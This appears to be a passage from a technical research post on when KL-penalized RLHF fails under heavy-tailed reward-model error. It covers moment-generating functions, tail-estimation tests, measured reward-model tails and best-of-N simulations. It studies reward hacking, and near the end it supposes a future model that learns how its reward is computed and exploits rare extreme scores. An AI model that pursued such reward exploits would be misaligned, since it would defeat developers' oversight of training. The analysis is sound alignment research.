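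If dependence matters this much, the theory may predict very little. A commenter under *When is Goodhart catastrophic* called its practical advice almost empty, because it asks developers either to make errors light-tailed or to explain why dependence works in their favor. The commenter thought independence was unrealistic, which left only the second option. The reply agreed that independence is a strong assumption but expected similar results under much weaker ones. The example with zero error outside a middle range shows that it is not enough for errors to be unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V.

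In a later online discussion, another reader argued that without independence the theory can justify almost any outcome. Kwa agreed that conclusions about V require an assumption about how V and X vary together. Kwa still expected errors to have heavier tails than utility by default, because reward hacking often produces very high scores. The outcome would then depend mainly on how good the outputs with extreme errors are. Kwa thought that a huge overestimate of an output's reward gave little reason to expect the output to be good. Kwa also acknowledged that errors might stay smaller than utility if the reward model is as capable as the policy and developers keep updating it with new data.

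## What variance, kurtosis and longer lists of moments can show

A developer who knows the exact variance and kurtosis of a reward error still cannot tell whether the error has an MGF. Adding any finite number of higher moments does not help, because whether an MGF exists depends on how fast the moments grow over the whole infinite sequence.

### Kurtosis and the missing MGF

Skewness and kurtosis are the averages of the third and fourth powers of an error's signed distance from its mean, measured in standard deviations. A Gaussian has kurtosis 3, and excess kurtosis is kurtosis minus 3. *Dataset meta-level and statistical features affect machine learning performance* states the common rule that kurtosis identifies data as heavy-tailed or light-tailed relative to the normal distribution. This rule does not work as a test for a missing MGF, because an error with an MGF can have higher kurtosis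 than an error without one.

| Error | Skewness | Excess kurtosis | Positive θ with a finite MGF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal with σ = 0.1, times a random sign | 0 | −1.96 | none |
| Gaussian | 0 | 0 | all |
| Lognormal with σ = 0.52, times a random sign | 0 | 0 | none |
| Lognormal with σ = 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.10 | none |
| Laplace, scale 1 | 0 | 3 | below 1 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2 | 6 | below 1 |
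| Fixed bonus on one output in a million | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | all |

The Laplace distribution has density exp(−|x|)/2, and its MGF is 1/(1 − θ²) for |θ| < 1. Its excess kurtosis is almost three times that of the lognormal with σ = 0.25, yet the penalized objective has a maximum with Laplace scores whenever β is above 1 and has no maximum with the lognormal scores at any β.

The third row matches the Gaussian more closely than the table shows. Let σ² = (ln 3)/4, and let X be exp(σZ − σ²) with a random sign, where Z is standard Gaussian. The odd moments are zero, the second is 1 and the fourth is exp(4σ²) = 3, so the first five moments equal those of a standard Gaussian. The sixth is 27, compared with 15 for the Gaussian. X exceeds 10 about twice in ten million draws, while a standard Gaussian does so about once in 10²³.

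The last row shows the opposite mistake, which is to infer a heavy tail from a large kurtosis. An error that adds a fixed bonus to one output in a million has an enormous kurtosis, but it is bounded, so its MGF is finite everywhere. Kurtosis also doesn't depend on scale. It is the same for a bonus of 0.001 as for a bonus of 1,000, although only the second is likely to be worth exploiting.

Kurtosis misses the far tail because it depends on only the first four moments. For a lognormal with μ = 0, multiplying the density by xⁿ moves the center of ln x from 0 to nσ², so the n-th moment comes mainly from values near exp(nσ²). With σ = 0.25, the fourth moment comes mainly from values around 1.28. At θ = 1, exp(x) overtakes the decay of the tail only near x = 240, where the 88th moment is centered.

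### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standardizing the rewards, as Ziegler and colleagues did, does not help either. Rescaling leaves the errors long-tailed, so they still have no MGF, and it does not change their skewness or kurtosis.

Dividing by a standard deviation s above 1 has the same effect as a larger β, because

E[U/s] − β KL(P‖Q) = (1/s)(E[U] − βs KL(P‖Q)).

Dividing a light-tailed reward by its standard deviation can give the objective a maximum it otherwise lacks. If scores are exponential with mean 10, the objective has no maximum at β = 2. Their standard deviation is also 10, so dividing by it is equivalent to using β = 20 on the original scale, where the objective has a maximum. For a lognormal reward, the objective has no maximum at any β, so the division doesn't help.

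### Matching any finite list

Adding more moments to kurtosis can't show that a reward error lacks a moment-generating function. For any distribution with n finite moments, some distribution on at most n + 1 points has exactly the same first n moments, and a distribution on finitely many points always has a moment-generating function. The matching result follows from a theorem that Schmüdgen (2020) proves in *Ten Lectures on the Moment Problem*. The theorem is usually named after Richter and Tchakaloff, but Schmüdgen thinks Hans Richter, who proved it in full generality in 1957, deserves sole credit.

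Each value x gives a vector (1, x, x², …, xⁿ), and the vector of moments is an average of these, so it lies in the cone they generate or on the cone's boundary, a case Schmüdgen handles by induction. By Carathéodory's theorem, any vector in a cone in n + 1 dimensions is a combination of at most n + 1 of the generating vectors, with nonnegative weights. The first coordinate of every vector here is 1, so the weights add up to 1 and are probabilities.

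An error with finitely many values has a finite MGF at every θ, so every finite list of moments is compatible with a light tail. Often fewer points are enough. With two points there are two values and one probability to choose, which allows a match of three moments. For the standard lognormal these are 1.649, 7.389 and 90.02. The two values are the roots of

x² − e^1.5(e + 1)x + e³ = 0,

and the mean then determines the probabilities. A third point allows a match of five moments.

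| Points | Values | Probabilities | Lognormal moments matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.31, 15.36 | 0.9757, 0.0243 | first three |
| 3 | 1.22, 12.18, 121.9 | 0.9608, 0.0392, 0.0000096 | first five |

The three-point error has the same skewness (6.2) and excess kurtosis (111) as the lognormal. With β = 10, the best value of the penalized objective is about 2.03 for the two-point error and infinite for the lognormal, although both errors have the same mean, variance and skewness.

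A finite list of moments cannot prove that an error is safe, either. For any light-tailed error with infinitely many possible values, there is a mixture with the same first n moments but no MGF. The mixture draws a tiny share of the outputs' errors from a lognormal and the rest from a distribution on finitely many points. The lognormal share changes the moments slightly, and the finite-point distribution can cancel that change exactly because the original vector of moments lies strictly inside the cone of possible moment vectors.

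Lindsay and Basak (2000), in *Moments Determine the Tail of a Distribution (But Not Much Else)*, find that a finite list of moments defines the tail much more sharply than the center. This seems to be the opposite conclusion, but it uses a different measure of sharpness, the absolute difference between two distributions' probabilities. Cook, in *If two random variables X and Y have the same first few moments*, states their bound on this difference. If two distributions share their first 2p moments, their probabilities of a value at or below x differ by at most 1/P(x), where P is a polynomial of degree 2p. With only the mean and variance, the bound is 1/(1 + d²), where d is the distance of x from the mean in standard deviations. Portnoy (2014), in *Exact Probability Bounds under Moment-matching Restrictions*, later showed that distributions matching Gaussian moments do not attain the bound.

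The mean and variance of a standard lognormal bound the probability of exceeding 100 at about 0.0005. The lognormal itself exceeds 100 with probability 0.000002, so another distribution with the same mean and variance could exceed it more than 200 times as often, or never. More moments tighten the bound, but it still shrinks only as a power of x. Whether an MGF exists depends on whether the tail shrinks at least exponentially, and such a bound is too loose to settle that.

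### The growth of the moments

The full sequence of moments does contain the answer. An error X has a finite MGF on an interval around zero exactly when some constant C satisfies

E|X|ⁿ ≤ Cⁿ n! for every n.

*Recent Developments on the Moment Problem* (Lin, 2017) lists this among several equivalent conditions, and both directions have short proofs. Suppose the average of exp(c|X|) is a finite number A. Since exp(c|x|) is at least (c|x|)ⁿ/n!, the n-th absolute moment is at most A n!/cⁿ. Conversely, if the bound holds, the series for the average of exp(θ|X|) has terms no larger than (Cθ)ⁿ, so it converges when θ is below 1/C.

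The next table gives the smallest C that satisfies the bound for each n listed. The error has an MGF near zero only if these values stay below some fixed number as n grows.

| Error | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 2 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 15 | 148 | 1,472 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10¹¹ |
| Standard lognormal | 33 | 1.4 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²¹⁴ |

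A Weibull error with shape k and scale 1 has n-th moment Γ(1 + n/k). For k ≥ 1 this never exceeds n!, so the bound n!Cⁿ holds with C = 1. For k < 1, the C needed to bound the n-th moment grows in proportion to n^(1/k − 1). For a lognormal error, it grows almost as fast as exp(nσ²/2) for every σ > 0.

Even a long list of moments may not show that an error has no moment-generating function. The function is finite near zero only if a single constant C satisfies E|X|^k ≤ k! C^k for every k. For the lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 0.25, the required C stays below 1 from the 2nd moment to the 122nd, but it eventually grows without bound.

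Absolute moments depend on both tails, but only overvalued outputs can undermine the KL penalty, so the condition should be applied to the larger of X and 0.

### Errors that their moments determine

The full list of moments does not always determine a distribution. The moment problem is the question of when it does, and mathematicians have four standard conditions for answering it. Any one of the first three is enough to show that no other distribution has the same moments.

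- **Cramér's condition:** the MGF is finite on an interval around zero.
- **Hardy's condition:** X is nonnegative and √X has a finite MGF for some θ above zero.
- **Carleman's condition:** for nonnegative X with moments mₙ, the sum of mₙ^(−1/(2n)) over all n is infinite. For an X of either sign, the sum uses m₂ₙ in place of mₙ.
- **Krein's condition:** for nonnegative X with density f, the integral of −log f(x²)/(1 + x²) over large x is finite. In this case other distributions do share all the moments.

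Hardy published his condition in 1917 and 1918, and according to Lin's survey it went almost unnoticed for a century. It follows from Cramér's condition. Multiplying √X by a random sign gives a variable Y whose odd moments are zero and whose even moments are the moments of X. If another nonnegative distribution had the same moments as X, the same construction would give another distribution with the same moments as Y. Cramér's condition rules this out if √X has an MGF.

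A Weibull error X with shape k has an MGF when k is at least 1. When k is at least ½ but less than 1, X has no MGF, but its moments still determine its distribution, because √X is a Weibull variable with shape 2k and has an MGF exactly when k is at least ½. When k is below ½, the moments no longer determine the distribution. Krein's condition applies there because −log f(x²) grows roughly as x^(2k), and the integral of x^(2k)/(1 + x²) is finite when 2k is less than 1.

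| Weibull shape k | MGF for some θ above zero | Do the moments determine the distribution? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | yes | yes |
| from ½ up to 1 | no | yes |
| below ½ | no | no |

Patie and Vaidyanathan (2018), in *Non-Classical Tauberian and Abelian Type Criteria for the Moment Problem*, find the same boundary at ½ for every density that stays within constant factors of exp(−x^k) at large x. Lin and Stoyanov state the boundary in terms of the ratio of successive moments, mₙ₊₁/mₙ. If this ratio grows no faster than n², the moments determine the distribution, but no higher power of n guarantees this. At shape ½ the moments are (2n)!, so the ratio grows as n².

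An error in the middle zone is fully determined by its moments, but the KL penalty still fails to control it. Errors in this zone also show how the MGF can disappear in a limit. For each n, there is an error that takes only finitely many values and has the same first n moments as a Weibull with shape ½. Each of these errors has a finite MGF at every θ, but as n grows their distributions converge to the Weibull, which has no MGF. The convergence follows from a theorem of Fréchet and Shohat, which Lin recounts.

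This zone exists only for errors with a lower limit. If an error X is symmetric, its even moments are the moments of X², whose tail has half the shape parameter of X's. The shape parameter of X must therefore be at least 1 for the moments to determine the distribution, as Schmüdgen's examples confirm. In *Recent Results on the Moment Determinacy of Probability Distributions*, Stoyanov (2014) gives the example of the cube of a Gaussian, which shares all its moments with other distributions, although the absolute value of the cube does not.

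Carleman's condition covers slightly more distributions than Hardy's. A density that behaves like exp(−√x/log x) at large x fails Hardy's condition, yet Patie and Vaidyanathan prove that its moments determine it. *On conditions under which a probability distribution is uniquely determined by its moments* (2019) calls Carleman's condition in a sense the best of the sufficient ones. But it is not necessary, so a finite sum does not by itself prove that another distribution has the same moments. For densities that decay regularly enough, Krein's condition establishes whether or not the moments determine the distribution. *New Checkable Conditions for Moment Determinacy of Probability Distributions* (Stoyanov, Lin and Kopanov, 2020) gives tests that do not require a differentiable density and extends some of them to discrete errors.

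### Heyde's lognormal family

Lognormal errors are never determined by their moments, however small σ is. Stieltjes found this in 1894, and Chris Heyde restated it in the language of probability in 1963. Let f be the standard lognormal density, and for any ε between −1 and 1 define

g(x) = f(x)[1 + ε sin(2π ln x)].

Every such g is a probability density with the same moments as f. Let y = ln x. Multiplying f by xⁿ shifts the center of the Gaussian density of y to n. The shifted density is symmetric about n, and because n is a whole number, sin(2πy) takes opposite values at equal distances on either side of n. The sine term therefore integrates to zero for every n.

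For a lognormal with other parameters μ and σ, the sine becomes sin(2π(ln x − μ)/σ²). According to an answer on Stack Exchange, Heyde's result also covers lognormals shifted by a constant, so if we subtract the mean from the error, the moments still don't determine its distribution.

Probabilities can differ a good deal within this family. The chance of an error between 1 and 1.65 is 19% for the lognormal itself, 31% at ε = 1 and 7% at ε = −1. But none of these distributions has an MGF. For a nonnegative error, the series for the MGF at positive θ depends only on the moments, so errors with the same moments have the same MGF there. More generally, if an error is light-tailed in both directions, its even moments satisfy the growth condition, and so do those of any other error with the same moments. A heavy-tailed error therefore cannot share all its moments with an error that has two light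 tails.

An error's moments do not determine whether it is long-tailed or subexponential. Stoyanov also gives discrete errors with the same moments as the lognormal. One of them takes the values eʲ for every integer j, with probabilities proportional to exp(−j²/2). It exceeds 148 with probability 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ but 149 with probability only 6 × 10⁻⁹, because e⁵ is about 148.4 and the next possible value is about 403. Similar drops occur at every higher possible value, so this error is neither long-tailed nor subexponential.

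This changes how selection affects true utility. Let V be standard Gaussian and independent of the error, and suppose we keep only outputs with a proxy reward of at least e⁵ + 1, about 149.4. With lognormal error, the expected V of these outputs is about 0.035. With the discrete error it is about 1.5, because an output with an error of e⁵ passes only if its V is at least 1, and larger errors are far rarer. At thresholds of eʲ + 1, expected V under the discrete error tends to 1.53 as j grows, while under the lognormal it returns to zero. So selection can affect true utility quite differently under two errors that have identical moments of every order and both defeat the KL penalty.

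## Why samples of reward scores can look safe

A developer has to estimate the moments of a reward error from a sample of scored outputs. A sample contains finitely many finite scores, so its moments are finite, and so is its average of exp(θX) at every θ, even when the true values are infinite.

For example, suppose the errors are lognormal with μ = 0 and σ = 1, and β is 10, so that θ = 0.1. The average of exp(θX) over a sample of 16,000 errors is typically about 1.22, and it is below 2 in about 96% of such samples. The infinite mean starts to show at about 4 million errors. The largest of them is typically near 152, where exp(θX) is also about 4 million, so this one error adds about 1 to the average.

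### The turning point

Tilting multiplies the error's density f(x) by exp(x/β). If the error has no MGF, this factor eventually grows faster than the density decays. The turning point is the value of x at which the tilted density stops falling and starts to rise.

To find it, set the derivative of log f(x) + x/β to zero. For a lognormal error this gives

x = β(1 + (ln x − μ)/σ²).

With μ = 0, σ = 1 and β = 10, the equation has two solutions. The smaller, near 0.38, is the peak of the tilted density, and the larger, near 49, is the turning point. When β is 1 or less, the tilted density never falls.

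For a Weibull error with shape k, the condition is

x/β = kx^k + 1 − k,

and when x is large the solution is close to (kβ)^(1/(1−k)). As k approaches 1, the exponent 1/(1−k) grows without limit, which can put the turning point extremely far out. With k = 0.9 and β = 2 the approximation gives 1.8¹⁰, or 357, and the exact value is 359.

Errors just above the turning point carry little weight in the tilted distribution, so how much the errors above that point matter depends on how far the scores extend. Suppose the errors have a maximum, as they must when there are finitely many outputs. The last two columns of the table give the maximum at which half of the tilted policy's outputs have errors above the turning point, and the probability that an error from the original distribution exceeds that value.

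| Error | β | Turning point | Probability of a larger error | Highest value for a half share | Probability of a larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape ½ | 10 | 34 | 0.003 | 103 | 4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 10 | 49 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 164 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 100 | 764 | 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3,800 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Weibull, shape 0.9 | 2 | 359 | 3 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | 997 | 10⁻²¹⁷ |

The first two cases are dangerous in practice. Ziegler and colleagues trained on 2 million sampled outputs. That many draws from the base policy would include about 100 lognormal errors above 49 and have about a 29% chance of including one above 164. With β = 100, the first error above the turning point would take about 60 billion draws. For the Weibull with shape 0.9, no conceivable amount of sampling would produce an error above the turning point, so the missing MGF matters only in the limit.

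These values of β depend on the units of the error. If the developer rescales the lognormal errors to variance 1, β = 4.6 has the same effect as β = 10 here. A smaller β brings the turning point closer.

The same concern arises outside machine learning. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) examines how estimates of rare events change when the data leave out the far tail, and finds that the omission does the most harm when the tails are heavy. Its theory covers power laws, and its experiments also include a lognormal and a Weibull with shape ½.

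### Why no test can certify an MGF

Suppose a developer tests samples of 16,000 errors to decide whether their distribution has an MGF, and Gaussian samples pass 95% of the time. If each error instead has a one-in-a-million chance of coming from a lognormal rather than the Gaussian, the resulting mixture has no MGF. But with probability 98.4%, a sample from the mixture contains no lognormal errors and is an ordinary Gaussian sample. Samples from the mixture therefore pass at least 93% of the time.

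Shrinking the lognormal share pushes this figure as close to 95% as we like. The same argument works for any light-tailed error and any sample size. A test that wrongly certifies errors without an MGF at most 5% of the time can therefore certify light-tailed errors at most 5% of the time, which makes it useless.

A test on a finite sample cannot prove that the MGF is missing. For any fixed sample size, cutting off a lognormal at a high enough level gives a bounded error, which has an MGF, but whose samples will almost certainly look the same as those from the full lognormal.

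Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*, proved the related theorem about means. It applies to a class of distributions with finite means that includes mixtures of its members and distributions with every possible mean. If a test rejects a mean of zero at most 5% of the time whenever the mean is zero, it also rejects at most 5% of the time when the mean is something else. The proof takes one distribution and mixes in a tiny share of another whose mean is very far away. *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) points out that the result holds even if all moments exist. Romano (2004), in *On Non‐parametric Testing, the Uniform Behaviour of the t‐test, and Related Problems*, extended it to other testing problems.

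Collecting more data until the answer seems clear does not help. In *Can the finiteness of a mean be tested?*, Hawkins (1997) proved that no test that chooses when to stop sampling can both be sure to stop eventually and decide, with arbitrarily high probability of being right, whether a nonnegative variable has a finite mean. This matters for MGFs because the MGF of X is finite at θ exactly when exp(θX) has a finite mean.

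Useful tests therefore need assumptions about the parts of the distribution that the sample does not reach. Aliakbarpour, Biswas and colleagues (2020), in *Testing Tail Weight of a Distribution Via Hazard Rate*, assume that the density is bounded, never rises and changes smoothly. Their test sorts the sample into buckets with equal numbers of observations and measures how quickly the buckets lengthen. For exponential data, a bucket's length is proportional to 1/(1 − z), where z is the fraction of the sample below it, and faster growth than this means that the hazard rate is falling.

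The test can detect a hazard rate that falls steeply enough over a large enough share of the probability. For a Weibull with shape below 1, Aliakbarpour and colleagues point to the smallest 63% of values as such a region. Much of the evidence can therefore come from the center of the distribution. The test's assumptions also exclude the lognormal, because its density rises before it falls.

A distribution can have a falling hazard rate and still have an MGF. An equal mixture of two exponentials with means 1 and 10 has a hazard rate that falls from 0.55 toward 0.1, yet its MGF is finite for θ below 0.1. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) warns that counting finite moments and checking for an MGF also lead to different conclusions about whether the lognormal is heavy-tailed.

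### Hill plots

The Hill estimator is a common tool for measuring tails. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the K largest scores to the (K+1)th largest. If the tail is a power law proportional to x^(−a), this average is close to 1/a. A Hill plot shows the estimate for many values of K, and for a power law the estimate should level off at a positive value over some range of K.

The number 1/a is a case of the extreme-value index, which describes the shape of the distribution of excesses over a high threshold. The index is positive for power laws and negative for distributions with an upper limit near which the density behaves like a power of the distance to that limit. It is zero for Gaussian, exponential and lognormal distributions and for Weibulls of every shape. (The "Weibull domain" in extreme-value theory refers to a negative index, so it does not include Weibull distributions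 with unlimited upper tails.) *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* (2011) notes that an index of zero does not distinguish the different tail weights within this group. *Bayesian Estimation of Extreme Quantiles and the Exceedance Distribution for Paretian Tails* (2025) puts the exponential and the lognormal in the same class, though only the exponential has an MGF.

The next table gives the average value of the Hill estimate for large samples, using different shares of the highest scores.

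| Scores | Top 10% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% | Has an MGF for some θ above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean 0 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.08 | yes |
| Exponential | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.13 | yes |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.28 | no |
| Weibull, shape ½ | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.26 | no |
| Pareto, index 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |

Only the Pareto estimate stabilizes. The other four fall toward zero, whether or not the MGF exists. A Hill plot that does not stabilize is therefore evidence against a power law, but it does not rule out lognormal or Weibull errors.

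The estimator returns a number even when the data have no power-law tail. *SHIFT* (2026) reports estimates of a around 9 or 10 on simulated data with Gaussian jumps, where the estimates do not indicate which moments exist. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate. For exponential scores, adding 10 lowers the top-1% estimate from 0.18 to 0.06 but leaves the MGF finite at the same values of θ. This matters for reward models fitted to comparisons, because comparisons determine only the differences between scores.

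### Exponential plots, mean excesses and Weibull-tail estimators

An exponential probability plot compares the sorted scores with the values expected from an exponential distribution. Exponential scores give a straight line, lighter tails bend it downward and heavier tails bend it upward. The slope at each point is the reciprocal of the hazard rate. For a Weibull with shape ½ and scale 1, the slope is 9.2 at the top 1% of scores and 13.8 at the top 0.1%. For a standard lognormal, it is 3.8 and 6.5 at the same points. Both slopes grow without limit farther into the tail.

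The slope also gives a rough warning of the turning point. The product exp(x/β) P(X > x) stops falling where the slope equals β. With β = 10, this happens near x = 25 for the Weibull and x = 39 for the lognormal, somewhat before their turning points at 34 and 49. A slope that approaches β within the sample is therefore a reason for concern, regardless of the shape of the far tail.

Even this plot can mislead about the MGF. For a lognormal error with σ = 0.25, the slope falls until errors become rarer than about one in 4,600, so in a sample of 16,000 the curve would bend downward for all but the top three or four scores. But such an error is not necessarily dangerous. At β = 1, almost four times the error's standard deviation, the tilted density starts rising again near 69, and the probability of a larger error is about 2 × 10⁻⁶⁴. If β is below 0.16, however, the tilted density rises everywhere.

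A mean-excess plot shows the average amount by which scores above a threshold u exceed it. For exponential scores with mean 1, this average is 1 at every threshold. For a Weibull with shape ½ it is 2(√u + 1), which gives 8.3 at u = 10 and 22 at u = 100. For a standard lognormal it is 4.9 and 25 at the same thresholds. If the mean excess stays below some limit at all thresholds, the MGF exists. But few scores exceed the highest thresholds, so the plot is noisiest where we need it to judge whether the mean excess keeps growing.

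Weibull-tail estimators measure the shape more directly. If the tail is exp(−x^k), the i-th largest of n scores is roughly (log(n/i))^(1/k). Plotting the logarithm of each score against log log(n/i) gives a line with slope 1/k. This slope, called the Weibull-tail coefficient, is ½ for Gaussians and 1 for exponentials, and a value above 1 indicates a missing MGF. *Estimation of the Weibull tail-coefficient with linear combination of upper order statistics* (2011) gives a Hill-type version, which divides the total rise in log scores by the total rise in log log(n/i). With the top K scores, its standard error is about the coefficient divided by √K. *Improvements in the estimation of the Weibull tail coefficient* (2023) compares several estimators.

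The accuracy guarantee requires K to be much smaller than (log n)², which is only about 106 for a sample of n = 30,000. Even with K = 100, the standard error would be 10% of the coefficient. That is precise enough to distinguish a Weibull with shape ½ (coefficient 2) from an exponential (coefficient 1), but not a Weibull with shape 0.9 (coefficient 1.11). A lognormal has no fixed coefficient because its slope keeps rising. With σ = 1, the slope is already 1.7 at the top 1%, but with σ = 0.25 it stays below 1 until errors become as rare as one in 10¹³.

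Fitting the extreme-value index is no easier. *On the penultimate tail behavior of Weibull-type models* shows that, for Weibull shape k, the largest of n scores behave as if the index were about (1/k − 1)/log n. For 30,000 scores, this is 0.10 at shape ½ and 0.01 at shape 0.9. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) gives the standard error of the usual estimate, which is about 0.06 when 300 scores exceed the threshold and the index is near zero.

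### Measured tails of reward models

Kwa and colleagues used two open reward models, one based on the 1.4-billion-parameter model Pythia and the other called Starling 7B-alpha, to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also had the chat model Llama 2 7B write 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens, each starting from five random tokens, and scored these with Starling.

| Reward model | Inputs | What the plots showed |
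|---|---|---|
| Pythia-based | random tokens | approximately Gaussian |
| Starling | random tokens | heavier than Gaussian, with one outlier in the exponential plot and a Hill estimate near 0.20 in part of the range |
| Starling | text written by Llama | approximately Gaussian with a left skew, a downward bend in the exponential plot and no stable Hill estimate |

They called the second result ambiguous and gave more weight to the third, because a chat model is a more realistic base policy than random tokens. They concluded that the rewards were consistent with light tails.

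Their Hill plots are weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. For the text written by Llama, they reasoned that the plot should stabilize if the tails were heavy, and that it gave no evidence of heavy tails because it did not. This holds for power laws, but the plot would not have stabilized for lognormal or Weibull scores either. For the random tokens, a true index of 0.20 would mean a power law with no fifth moment, and so no MGF. But exponential scores give an estimate of 0.18 when it is computed from the top 1% of scores, and a lognormal with σ = 0.65 gives 0.22 from the top 1% and 0.18 from the top 0.1%, so an estimate near 0.20 does not distinguish a power law from either of them.

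The downward bend in the exponential plot is better evidence. Scores distributed like a standard lognormal or a Weibull with shape ½ would have bent the plot upward, so the downward bend is evidence against the errors most likely to cause trouble at moderate β. But a sample of 16,000 can show little about outputs whose total probability is well below one in 16,000.

Kwa and colleagues therefore also ran an automated search for inputs with high scores. The best input scored 2.2377 and had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸². A directed search can evidently find outputs that sampling never would, so outputs above a turning point can be very rare and still be found. In this case the reward was small. A policy that produced this input 1% of the time and otherwise followed the base policy would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the base policy.

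The paper gives the resulting gain in reward as 0.02571, but its expression, 0.01 × (2.2377 − 0.3329), equals 0.019. Adding the two scores instead of subtracting them gives the printed figure, so the base score may have lost a minus sign. Either gain is very small for a divergence of 13 nats. If the scores were Gaussian, exponential tilting would gain about five standard deviations at that divergence. The search covered only a small part of the possible inputs.

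*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) reports scores from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 that also point toward light tails within the sampled range. Its example uses 5,000 samples for each of two partial answers that a small Llama model wrote to a competition mathematics problem. The main body of the scores is often skewed, but the upper tail closely follows a truncated Gaussian. The paper assumes a Gaussian tail to predict rewards beyond the sample. That assumption guarantees an MGF, but 5,000 samples cannot confirm that the tail stays Gaussian beyond the highest scores observed.

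*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) has far more data, with 10,000 scored responses for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Each response is either correct or incorrect, so true utility is constant within each group and all the spread in its scores is error. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect responses often had a larger variance. One reward model was an exception. As in the earlier example with Gaussian errors, unequal variances can do harm even without a heavy tail.

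*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* contrasts its analysis of each prompt's tail with Kwa and colleagues' study of a whole population of inputs. Pooling prompts can create a heavy tail that no single prompt has, for example if scores are Gaussian for every prompt but their standard deviation varies widely between prompts. It can also hide one prompt with very heavy-tailed errors among thousands of harmless ones.

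### Best-of-Tails and its meaning of "heavy"

In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) estimate the tail of the reward scores for each prompt and use it to decide how strongly to trust the reward model. Their method draws N responses to a prompt, scores them and selects one. It rescales the scores to lie between 0 and 1, so their MGF is always finite and "heavy-tailed" cannot have its usual meaning.

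"Heavy" here describes how many responses score close to the maximum. The method assumes that a response scores within u of the maximum with probability about u^(1/κ), and it estimates κ by applying the Hill estimator to the reciprocal of each response's gap from the maximum. A large κ counts as heavy. If the maximum is 1, about 79% of responses score above 0.9 when κ = 10, but only one in 10¹⁰ does when κ = 0.1.

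The two meanings can give opposite labels. For example, if we draw lognormal scores with σ = 1, discard those above 100 and divide the rest by 100, the estimate of κ from about 1,000 responses would be around 0.04. The method classifies this as light because few responses score near the maximum. But the original scores have no MGF and, at β = 10, have a turning point that sampling can reach.

The method reweights responses almost exponentially when κ is small, as a KL penalty does, and moves toward linear reweighting when κ is large, which gives high scores less weight. The switch is centered on the median κ across prompts, so about half the prompts count as relatively heavy-tailed whatever the reward model. Hsu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, multiple-choice and instruction-following tasks with up to 1,024 responses per prompt. With many responses, always choosing the highest-scoring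 one often reduced true reward, and linear reweighting stopped improving early. The adaptive method generally avoided both problems.

The estimate for each prompt is noisy because it uses only the top √N scores. With 50 responses, it uses seven scores and has a standard error of about 38%. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge high variance in smaller samples and warn that the estimate can be misleading when the scores have several separate peaks. Their experiments support a useful rule for selecting responses, but they don't test whether the underlying reward errors have an MGF.

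### Would developers notice the outliers?

A post announcing the result of Kwa and colleagues first said that it could be impossible to tell from a policy's actions whether it was exploiting rare, extreme rewards. One reader objected that training would have to sample some outputs with such rewards to learn the policy, and that rewards high enough to change the policy despite being so rare should be trivial to catch as outliers. Kwa called the criticism fair and changed "impossible" to "difficult".

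The calculations support the objection for ordinary training. With Weibull scores of shape ½, the threshold policy that gains 1 unit of reward at t = 10,000 produces a score above 10,000 about once in 10,000 outputs, while the average score under the base policy is 2. In 2 million outputs, about 200 would score above 10,000, and a developer who logged the highest scores would notice them immediately. At t = 10⁸, the same number of outputs would probably include none with a score above t, but then training would have no such outputs to reinforce.

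The reader allowed for one exception, a model that had worked out how its reward was computed and aimed to maximize it. Such a model might produce an extreme output without having done so in training, but the reader considered this a much more specific and speculative story. Kwa's remaining concern was also about future systems, which might optimize well in unfamiliar situations or learn from some internal form of reinforcement that people cannot inspect. Kwa gave the example of an agent that simulates situations without acting them out, but had no particular sense that the field was moving in that direction.

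## Training and selection experiments with heavy-tailed error

Sampled scores from open reward models look approximately light-tailed, so researchers who want to observe heavy-tailed error usually add it themselves. They have done so in simulations of best-of-N selection and in reinforcement learning with small language models.

### Best-of-N simulations

In an appendix, Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-N selection by drawing a utility V and an independent error X for each candidate and keeping the candidate with the highest proxy reward, V + X. They varied N from 1 to 65,536 and ran 100 trials. V followed either a normal distribution or a Student t-distribution with 10 degrees of freedom, scaled to a standard deviation of 2. The error was normal, lognormal, Student t with 3 or 5 degrees of freedom, or Lévy. All the errors had a standard deviation of 1 except the Lévy error, whose variance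 is infinite. For the other errors, most of the variation in proxy reward therefore came from utility.

With normal error, V kept rising with N. If V is normal too, its expected value is four fifths of the winning proxy reward, or about 7.7 at N = 65,536. With lognormal or Student t error, V rose and then fell in five of the six combinations, and the fall began at around N = 100 or 1,000. In the sixth, which paired t error (5 degrees of freedom) with t utility, Kwa and colleagues put the peak at around 100,000 and reported a decline afterwards, although their stated range of N ends at 65,536. With Lévy error, V never rose much above zero. A Lévy error of unit scale exceeds 10, which is five standard deviations of V, in about a quarter of draws.

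A rough calculation explains where the peaks fall. The table gives the N at which the 1 − 1/N quantile of the error becomes as large as that of the utility. The errors have mean zero, and the lognormal has σ = 1 before rescaling.

| Error | Normal utility | Student t utility, 10 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | 180 | 280 |
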